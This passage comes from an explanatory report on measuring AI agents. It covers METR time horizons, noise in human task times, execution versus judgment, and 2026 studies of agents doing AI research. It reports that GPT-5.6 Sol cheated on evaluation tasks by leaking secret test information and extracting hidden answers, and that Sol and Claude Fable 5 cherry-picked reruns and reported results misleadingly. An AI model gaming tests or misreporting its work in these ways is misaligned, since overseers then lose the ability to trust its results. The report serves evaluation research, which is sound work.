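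The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks partly because they were easy to exploit. Keeping up gets harder as models get better at finding loopholes. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the scoring rule will affect the slope of the trend as well as individual points.

### Checking the human times

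The method depends on how long tasks take people, and those times are known only roughly. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert guesses it uses for untimed tasks are within about a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind can still bias the measured horizon, because the largest entries in any noisy list tend to be overestimates. The tasks listed as longest are probably somewhat shorter than listed, so a model that succeeds on them appears to have a longer horizon than it should.

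METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to a suite with no noise. With the usual formula, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. METR is very unsure of this estimate and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. For models before Opus 4.5, noise in the task lengths made little difference.

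ErnestScribbler went further in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the doubling time. METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for some times resting on very few attempts, some people failing, and some tasks having only an estimate from METR. This widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

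The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, matters most for models whose horizons fall inside it, mainly those from around the time of GPT-4. Allowing for it substantially changed the estimates for the six models with horizons of 2–15 minutes and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

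This hardly bends METR's line. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it passed, on a scale that isn't measured in time. When they stretched that scale to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical (R² was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their explanation is that a model's score depends on its results across the whole suite, and difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside the flat stretch. So METR's line is a good record of growing ability, even though the minutes on its axis are unreliable for the models in the middle.

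### Why the rate holds up better than the levels

A systematic error in the horizons does much less damage to the doubling time than to the horizons themselves. Suppose that a model released d months after some starting date has a horizon of

log₂ h = a + d/D

where D is the doubling time and a is the height of the line at the start. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is wrong by c as well, and the formula becomes

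log₂(ch) = (a + log₂ c) + d/D

The line moves up or down but D stays the same, so an error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 can leave the doubling time unchanged. It also wouldn't change the date when models reach the suite's longest tasks, because the lengths of those tasks would be wrong by the same factor.

Errors that affect new models more than old ones change the measured growth rate, but the effect is smaller when the trend covers many doublings. On the January 2026 suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is really 40% lower, as it was without the public tasks, there were 6.9 doublings, and the doubling time rises by only about 10%, to 5.0 months.

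An error distorts the estimated doubling time more over a short period, because it is spread across fewer doublings. The fastest published doubling times come from the shortest periods, so the figures that attract the most attention are also among the most sensitive to error.

Other ways of summarising the same results also leave the rate roughly unchanged. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced METR's logistic curves for 18 models with curves fitted under fewer assumptions about their shape. The doubling time was 111–121 days using the 80% horizon and about 130 days using a measure based on the whole curve, compared with METR's own figure of 131 days for models since 2023. This agreement is reassuring about the statistics but not about the tasks, since all of these estimates rely on METR's data.

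True growth could still be faster than measured, because the people timed on the harder tasks may have been stronger. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility, which the available data can't confirm or rule out. Stronger people presumably work faster, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. New models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, while old models' horizons would be about right. For example, if a typical professional needed twice as long as recorded on the long tasks, there would be one more doubling between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and the doubling time would be 4.0 months instead of 4.6. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

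Noise in the longest task lengths has the opposite effect, making the newest models look better than they are. So did a mistake METR found in its own fitting procedure, which until March 2026 contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. There is no good reason to expect these biases to cancel exactly. Timing more people on the longest tasks would help, but that is unlikely to get easier because a single attempt at a 200-hour task takes a professional five weeks.

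### Does a straight line have to stay straight?

METR chose an exponential trend because it found that steady doubling matched its original data, which ran to March 2025, much better than either growth by a constant number of minutes or a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity. METR also considered an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, but the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Until growth slows visibly, small changes in the data give very different estimates of where it will level off.

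Fitting the past well is therefore a weak test of a model. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January 2026 data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months doesn't include uncertainty about which model is right, because it assumes that growth is exponential and covers only uncertainty about the rate.

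The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length beyond about a day. It may level off again for a stretch, in which case horizons would shoot up while ability grew at its usual pace, or it may rise steeply, in which case horizons would seem to stall. An extrapolation from 40 hours to 200 falls within this range.

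Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of change. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that it has hit a wall. Time horizons have an advantage over most benchmark scores because hours mean something outside the test. But doubling from one hour to two may be a very different achievement from doubling from 100 to 200, and the chart shows both as the same rise.

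The rate may also depend on the kind of work measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have pushed for improvement and a program can easily check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Most of METR's tasks are easy to check, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is a good estimate for that kind of work but a poor guide to how quickly agents' judgment is improving. Faisal reports that models still fell short of people on judgment in the November update.

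## Why is better execution hard to tell from better judgment?

A test that records only passes and failures can't show what an agent got right. Suppose Dana's agent has to get twelve things right to move the budget meeting. Ten are execution: reading six calendars, finding a free hour, booking a room, giving up the old one and sending the invitation. The other two are judgment calls: whether to look for reasons Friday might not work and, after learning that Omar is ill, whether to go ahead or ask Dana. Say the agent gets each execution step right 99% of the time and each judgment call right 70% of the time, and that all twelve are independent. These numbers are invented to show how the two kinds of skill combine.

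| What changes | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99¹⁰ × 0.70² | 44% |
| Execution improves to 99.9% | 0.999¹⁰ × 0.70² | 49% |
| Judgment improves to 85% | 0.99¹⁰ × 0.85² | 65% |
| A perfect check allows three tries at each judgment call | 0.99¹⁰ × (1 − 0.30³)² | 86% |

Removing 90% of the execution errors hardly helps, and even flawless execution would leave the agent with a 49% success rate. Halving the judgment errors helps much more. The check helps most, even though it doesn't change the agent's judgment. The agent still gets 30% of its first tries wrong, but it finds out immediately and tries again, so it fails a judgment call only if it is wrong three times in a row.

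Quick feedback can therefore hide a judgment gap. Programmers often get feedback within seconds, when a program crashes or a test fails. Dana's agent would get none until Friday at ten, when Omar doesn't turn up.

Kwa and colleagues saw models from 2024 and early 2025 recover from poor first decisions after getting feedback. One task involved an unfamiliar programming interface, and the instructions referred to a local file that explained it. The agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after getting an error message. Some of these runs succeeded, and the scoring program gave them the same pass as a run that had started by reading the file.

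The 86% is a best case, calculated as if each new try were independent of the last. Real agents often repeat their mistakes. An agent that makes a wrong call because it misunderstood the request is likely to get it wrong on the second try too.

Agents with different strengths can also have the same success rate. An agent with 95.2% execution and 85% judgment would succeed 44% of the time, just like the original. It would be the better choice for work with few steps and many decisions, but the test wouldn't show that.

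The same problem affects time horizons. If a task has 100 execution steps but still only two judgment calls, an agent with 99.9% execution and 70% judgment succeeds 44% of the time. Better execution alone has let it do a task with ten times as many steps at the same success rate. If the longer task also has ten times as many judgment calls, the agent almost never succeeds, and its judgment would have to improve from 70% to 96.5% to get back to 44%. If its judgment stayed at 70% but it had a perfect check and three tries at each call, it would succeed 52% of the time. So how strongly a growing horizon indicates better judgment depends on how many judgment calls the longer tasks contain and how many of them the agent can check, and the horizon measures neither.

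### What else can look like judgment

The people who write test tasks make many of the judgment calls themselves. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions. This makes the scoring fairer, since a good agent can fail a task just because the description is confusing, but working out what a confusing request means is part of most jobs. Naam sees a selection bias toward clear-cut tasks, because benchmark designers need results that a program can mark as right or wrong.

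Harnesses can supply judgment too. For OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues used a harness that had the model write a plan, then propose three actions that followed it and three that ignored it. The model scored all six actions twice, and the harness carried out the one with the best average. The harness thus made the model compare options before acting, which would seem thoughtful in a person. The researchers used a simpler harness for most other models, so part of the difference between o1 and its predecessors may come from the harness. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex.

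Records of real use have a different problem, because people choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of routine jobs and 40% of jobs that need judgment. If Dana gives it 80 routine jobs and 20 that need judgment, it succeeds at 80% overall. Once she learns to keep the jobs that need judgment for herself, its success rate rises to 90%, though the agent hasn't changed. The success rate can also fall when an agent improves, if people come to trust it with harder work.

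Choices like these can bias even a planned experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more programmers were declining to join METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably among the programmers AI helped most, so the study likely underestimated the speed-up from AI.

A right answer can also come from memory. An agent that has seen thousands of meeting requests might ask "Is anyone essential away?" out of habit, which works until the situation calls for something unusual. In software, the agent may even have seen the exact solution. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 argument that contamination, the leaking of test problems or their solutions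 into training data, now limits the benchmark.

Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out than a leaked solution. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the two-to-four-hour tasks in one early-2025 model's data came from cybersecurity contests. A model that had learned the standard tricks of such contests would have less need to judge which lead to follow. Human experts also rely on remembered patterns, so this shows that the test didn't require much judgment, not that the model lacks it.

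### Do agents fall behind on messier tasks?

Researchers have several ways of separating execution from judgment, and each could in principle work on Dana's agent.

| Method | What a researcher would do | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Score tasks for messiness | Compare weeks when somebody falls ill with ordinary weeks | Messy weeks may also involve more steps |
| Grade the work holistically | Ask Dana whether she would have kept the new meeting | Dana may have unusual preferences |
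| Remove feedback | Turn off the calendar's warnings about clashes | The agent may also miss simple slips, such as a wrong date |
| Count interventions | Count how often Dana corrects the agent | Dana may be too busy to notice mistakes |
| Read transcripts | Find where the agent should have opened the inbox | The right step is easier to see afterwards |

Messiness means the features of real work that clean test tasks lack. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of these features and had two contractors and a researcher mark which ones each of METR's longer tasks had, giving each task a score from 0 to 16. Several features have a lot to do with judgment. One is whether an agent could meet every stated condition and still produce something useless, such as a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to write each word. Others are whether a mistake could do permanent damage, whether the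 environment changes while the agent works, and whether the agent has to weigh goals without knowing how much each one counts. But the list also includes opponents who exploit weaknesses and the need to run several processes at once, which can be hard for reasons other than judgment.

The average task scored only 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

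Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain. This linear estimate can't extend very far, because it would put the success rate for a research paper roughly 47 to 96 points below that of an average task, and many success rates are too low to drop by that much.

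More surprisingly, success on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is some evidence that judgment was improving too. Suppose that clean tasks have no judgment calls and that agents get all the calls right in 70% of messy tasks. Better execution that adds 40 points on the clean tasks should then add only 28 on the messy ones, because bad calls would still cancel 30% of the gains. To gain 40 points on both, agents would have to improve at something else as well, such as judgment or learning from error messages. It's also possible that the cleaner tasks were running out of room for improvement.

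Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness factors partly because they seemed to cause problems for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. This choice also makes the scores less useful for much later models. Even the messiest tasks were only moderately messy, so the equal gains provide little evidence about work like writing a research paper.

People and agents don't always find the same things messy. One task was to find a fact in a folder of papers, and the original instructions said it was in "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the files meaningless names and leaving the report's name out of the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called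 "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it shows that when messiness is scored by what people find hard, a messier task can be easier for an agent.

### Would an expert accept the work?

Under holistic grading, work passes only if an expert would accept and use it. The results differ from automatic scores partly because of requirements that nobody wrote down, and recognising those requirements is part of judgment.

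METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one was missing some of the main function. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole job.

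The agent could have learned what the projects expected, because METR had chosen ones that discuss everything in public and document their standards, and it judged that the tasks needed no private knowledge. But a reminder to add documentation might have fixed some of the problems, in which case the agent lacked an instruction more than an ability. The sample was also very small, and these two projects are stricter than most.

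METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is better evidence. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers weren't told who had written what.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though the project had already accepted each one. METR counted 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. It counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

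That gap is too large to be noise, but only part of it concerns judgment. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed faults in execution. Others solved the problem with code that was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Avoiding those faults takes something closer to judgment, because the agent has to consider who will maintain the code later, though a written list of the conventions would prevent some of them.

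Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of accepted changes barely rose, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly improved code quality. An automatic grader would have shown good progress in the first step, when the maintainers saw little, and would have missed much of the progress in the second.

It is much less certain that the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

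The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, but the gap hasn't closed since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

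Holistic grading also depends on the grader. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to problems in METR's own code, knowing the project made the graders more consistent. The scores of different maintainers had a correlation of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for outside contractors.

It made an even bigger difference to the work itself. The problem maintainers found simplest, adding short comments to ten files, took them under five minutes, but the models failed at it in all 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context. The test used 2024 models and only a handful of problems, but one could hardly have predicted this failure from a score based on execution alone.

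### Removing feedback, counting corrections and reading transcripts

The most direct way to test whether feedback hides a judgment gap is to remove the feedback. In the example, the agent's success rate would then drop from 86% to 44%. Kwa and colleagues found something similar in existing tasks. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when each request for information carried a penalty, so it couldn't keep guessing. METR went further in its November 2026 update and asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

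But removing feedback also makes execution harder, because programmers and agents both rely on error messages to catch typing mistakes. If the agent in the example got only 97% of its execution steps right without feedback, its success rate would drop to 36% rather than 44%, and a researcher would be wrong to blame the whole drop on judgment. Giving people the same task without feedback would help by showing how much harder the task had become for everyone.

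Human interventions can be counted on real jobs, but the count means little without the success rate. If Dana makes both judgment calls herself, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with two interventions. If she makes neither, it succeeds only 44% of the time but looks more independent by the count alone, because there are no interventions. The count also depends on how closely people watch, which is presumably why experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do. And typing in a password counts the same as telling the agent that it has misunderstood the whole point of the meeting. These limits apply to the company records that use this method.

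Transcripts can show where a run went wrong. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a single main cause. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. So the newer model was much better at responding to feedback, while half of its failures came from stopping too soon, which is a matter of judgment. These are shares of failures rather than of all runs, and o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The figures therefore don't show that o1 was worse at knowing when to stop.

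Giving each failure a single cause also oversimplifies it. If Dana's agent never opens the inbox, books Friday and reports that everything is fine, a reader could blame the planning, the missing check or the false confidence. Readers who know how the run ended will tend to think the mistake was more obvious than it was.

Evaluators need to read successful runs too. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both took considerable skill at execution. Such a run can get the same automatic score as honest work, but a careful reader can see that the agent ignored the purpose of the task.

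### Is judgment just whatever nobody has measured yet?

A sceptic could say that "judgment" has no fixed meaning beyond whatever agents can't yet do. Recovering from a mistake looked like judgment when GPT-4 would repeat a failed command until it ran out of time, but it began to look like routine execution once newer models could do it. Interpreting a question sensibly has shifted in the same way. Asked to find the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o once considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones. If every skill stops counting as judgment once a model has it, the claim that agents lack judgment is true by definition, and no result could disprove it.

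Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability captures something connected with capability, not capability itself. On that view, a low score from maintainers and a low score on messy tasks needn't reflect the same weakness. They could be separate problems with separate fixes, such as better documentation habits for one and better search for the other.

A single score for judgment would be hard to defend, but researchers can test the parts of judgment one at a time if they say in advance what counts as good judgment. Two such parts are asking about a real gap in the instructions and holding back from a harmful action. Tests of both already exist, and an agent could pass them.

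Pairs of tasks can even separate judgment from execution numerically. A researcher could give Dana's agent one version of the job in which the instructions settle both judgment calls, and another in which the agent has to make them. The execution steps are identical, so their success rate cancels out when one result is divided by the other:

0.44/0.90 ≈ 0.49 = 0.70²

The researcher has recovered the agent's 70% judgment without directly observing any judgment calls. If a later model scored 49% on the harder version and 99% on the easier one, the ratio would still be 0.49, so the whole gain would have come from execution.

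This works only if the extra instructions don't also make the execution easier, and if the agent gets no feedback that lets it correct a bad call. It also needs an agreed right answer, which may not exist when the agent has to weigh Omar's absence against a deadline. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. When there is no agreed answer, researchers can still measure whether experts accept the agent's choices as often as they accept one another's.

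## How do agents do when no quick feedback tells them whether they are right?

Research is a hard test of judgment because a researcher can spend months on an idea before finding out whether it was any good. Other researchers, rather than a program, often evaluate the work. In 2026 several groups gave agents such research problems, nearly all about AI. The agents could do most of the engineering, but they often made poor decisions about what to try next and what their results meant. The studies are small, and how much they can show depends partly on how well human experts agree.

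### How well do experts agree with each other?

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how consistent its reviewing was in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers' personal opinions accounted for half of the differences in scores. The two committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly one paper in four, and rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

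Together, the last two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Of every 200 papers, both would accept 25, each would accept another 25 that the other rejected, and both would reject the remaining 125. The second committee would therefore accept only half of the papers the first accepted but reject five out of six of those it rejected, which makes a rejection more reliable than an acceptance.

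Disagreement also limits how well any judge can score, human or AI. If half of the variation in a reviewer's scores is personal to that reviewer, and reviewers' quirks are independent, the scores of two reviewers will have a correlation of 0.5. An ideal judge who scored only the quality that reviewers agree on would still have a correlation of just √0.5, or 0.71, with a single reviewer. Comparing the judge with the average of k reviewers raises that limit to

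√(k/(k + 1))

which is 0.89 for four reviewers. An AI reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 with one expert would therefore be doing as well as a second expert, even though it looks far from perfect.

### Two research questions, two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid the randomness of peer review by choosing the reviewers who knew each problem best. They took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent and had the paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, review the result like any other submission. They call this a shadow evaluation.

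One question was about the personas language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra credits for GPUs, the chips that run AI experiments.

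The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers.

The reviewers rejected both papers.

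| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong once they had their first results. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. After a quick test of the first method looked promising, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The data-shift agent tried six approaches to building a detector and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.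 Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Some invented numbers show why the leap was too big. Suppose that each approach has a 25% chance of working, and that a quick test detects a working approach only 40% of the time but never approves a useless one. After a failed test, the chance that the approach works is

(0.25 × 0.6)/(0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 17%

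Failing a test lowers an approach's chance of working only from 25% to 17%, which is hardly a reason to give up. If all six approaches fail their tests and are independent, the chance that at least one works is still 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. An agent with more than 100 hours left should have run bigger tests.

Claude Fable 5 made a similar mistake in a side experiment. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the harness, and it made sweeping changes based on a single case.

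The agents were better at finding faults in their own work than at deciding which ones mattered. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. But they listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

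The agents were also bad at judging when to stop. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

Two questions are a very small sample, although the same problems appeared in two pilot runs and in a rerun with a different model. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The study doesn't show how much a second expert would have agreed with them. Even if the agents' papers had been as good as those NeurIPS accepts, two independent committees would have rejected both about a quarter of the time. Such bad luck probably doesn't explain the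 results here, because the overall scores were at or near the bottom of the scale, the reviewers were confident, and the AI reviews pointed to the same faults.

The reasons for the failure are less certain. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or held on to an early belief for too long. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they read the logs. Some of the failures had causes other than poor judgment. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit because the agents lost track of instructions over several days. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so an agent that correctly concluded it had nothing worth publishing could not say so.

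The rerun helps to rule out a bad harness as the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the data-shift question in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same time and model budget. Its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new, although it found and used a real dataset, while the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

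In these experiments, people had already chosen a question worth asking, which is one of the hardest parts of research. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and turned them into five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions, and AI reviews were too generous in the shadow evaluations, so the favourable verdicts are weak evidence. The low novelty scores are stronger evidence because they go against that tendency. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area also changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people still strongly influenced the choice of question.

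### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026 that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions. Two models tried to invent a new way to train language models after their initial training. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

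The agents in this test could get feedback by training a model and checking its score. But the feedback was slow, expensive and noisy, so they had to choose their experiments carefully and decide which differences in score were real.

GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the part of the method that was within the rules achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

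Neither model's write-up made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the true average, and the method will seem to work to anyone who sees only that run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

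This failure differed from the one in the shadow evaluations, where the data-shift agent seems to have believed its weak evidence. The transcripts show that Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but they still reported their results misleadingly. Owen and Bye say this is probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

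The kind of task may have made a difference. In the shadow evaluation, where it had to satisfy a reviewer, the same GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. Epoch AI's test gave it a number to beat. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that an agent's honest reporting in one setting is weak evidence that it will report honestly in another.

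By the time Owen and Bye published, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which would give them an unfair advantage over older models. Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in connection with its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. If Astra remembered the paper, its high score is weak evidence that it could have come up with the idea itself.

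A low score from such a model is more informative. Even the models that knew the method fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when it was given the full text of the paper. So carrying out an idea was also difficult, and poor choices of what to try don't fully explain the first two models' low scores. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, which were weak evidence against a method that works. The data-shift agent may have made a similar mistake.

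These results come from a single task, and the human comparison is harsh on the agents because SDPO is a published success, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer human baseline would be a group of researchers with the same starting code and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main runs because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Agreement among experts matters less here than in the other studies because a program computes the main score, though people still had to decide what counted as new and which gains to exclude.

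### Designing tests and rating arguments

METR included two kinds of judgment task in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is hard because it requires choosing something worth measuring and foreseeing how the test could mislead, and nobody can check either quickly. The researchers were well placed to score the designs because designing evaluations is their job, but their scores also reflected one organisation's needs and tastes.

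According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, for instance by being sensible enough to discuss. The article doesn't define the bar or give any scores, so the rating shows at most that these models' designs are close to METR's minimum standard.

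In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning, but not whether it can produce it. It may use the same material as a task METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 in September, which came from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

Philosophers disagree a lot, so a low score on such a task could mean that the ratings are inconsistent. But if people and models judged the same arguments and were scored against the same ratings, inconsistency would have lowered both results, and the models' shortfall would be a real difference. Newsroom America doesn't report the size of the gap or how well the human raters agreed.

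In an earlier evaluation, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. That was only one task, but it suggests that a model can be unusually good at execution and still misjudge what matters.

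### Are agents improving at the hardest work to check?

Agents are probably getting better at this kind of work. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and a year later Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 did better when it was allowed to reason at length. In pilot runs without that reasoning, the model skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers, though those papers failed in the same basic ways as the later ones.

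The rate of improvement on hard-to-verify tasks is much harder to estimate. Time horizons grew about tenfold in the year to November 2026, but the grades "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be turned into a growth rate because nobody knows how far apart they are. The step between them might be most of the way to a useful evaluation or only the beginning. Matt Putz of METR, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

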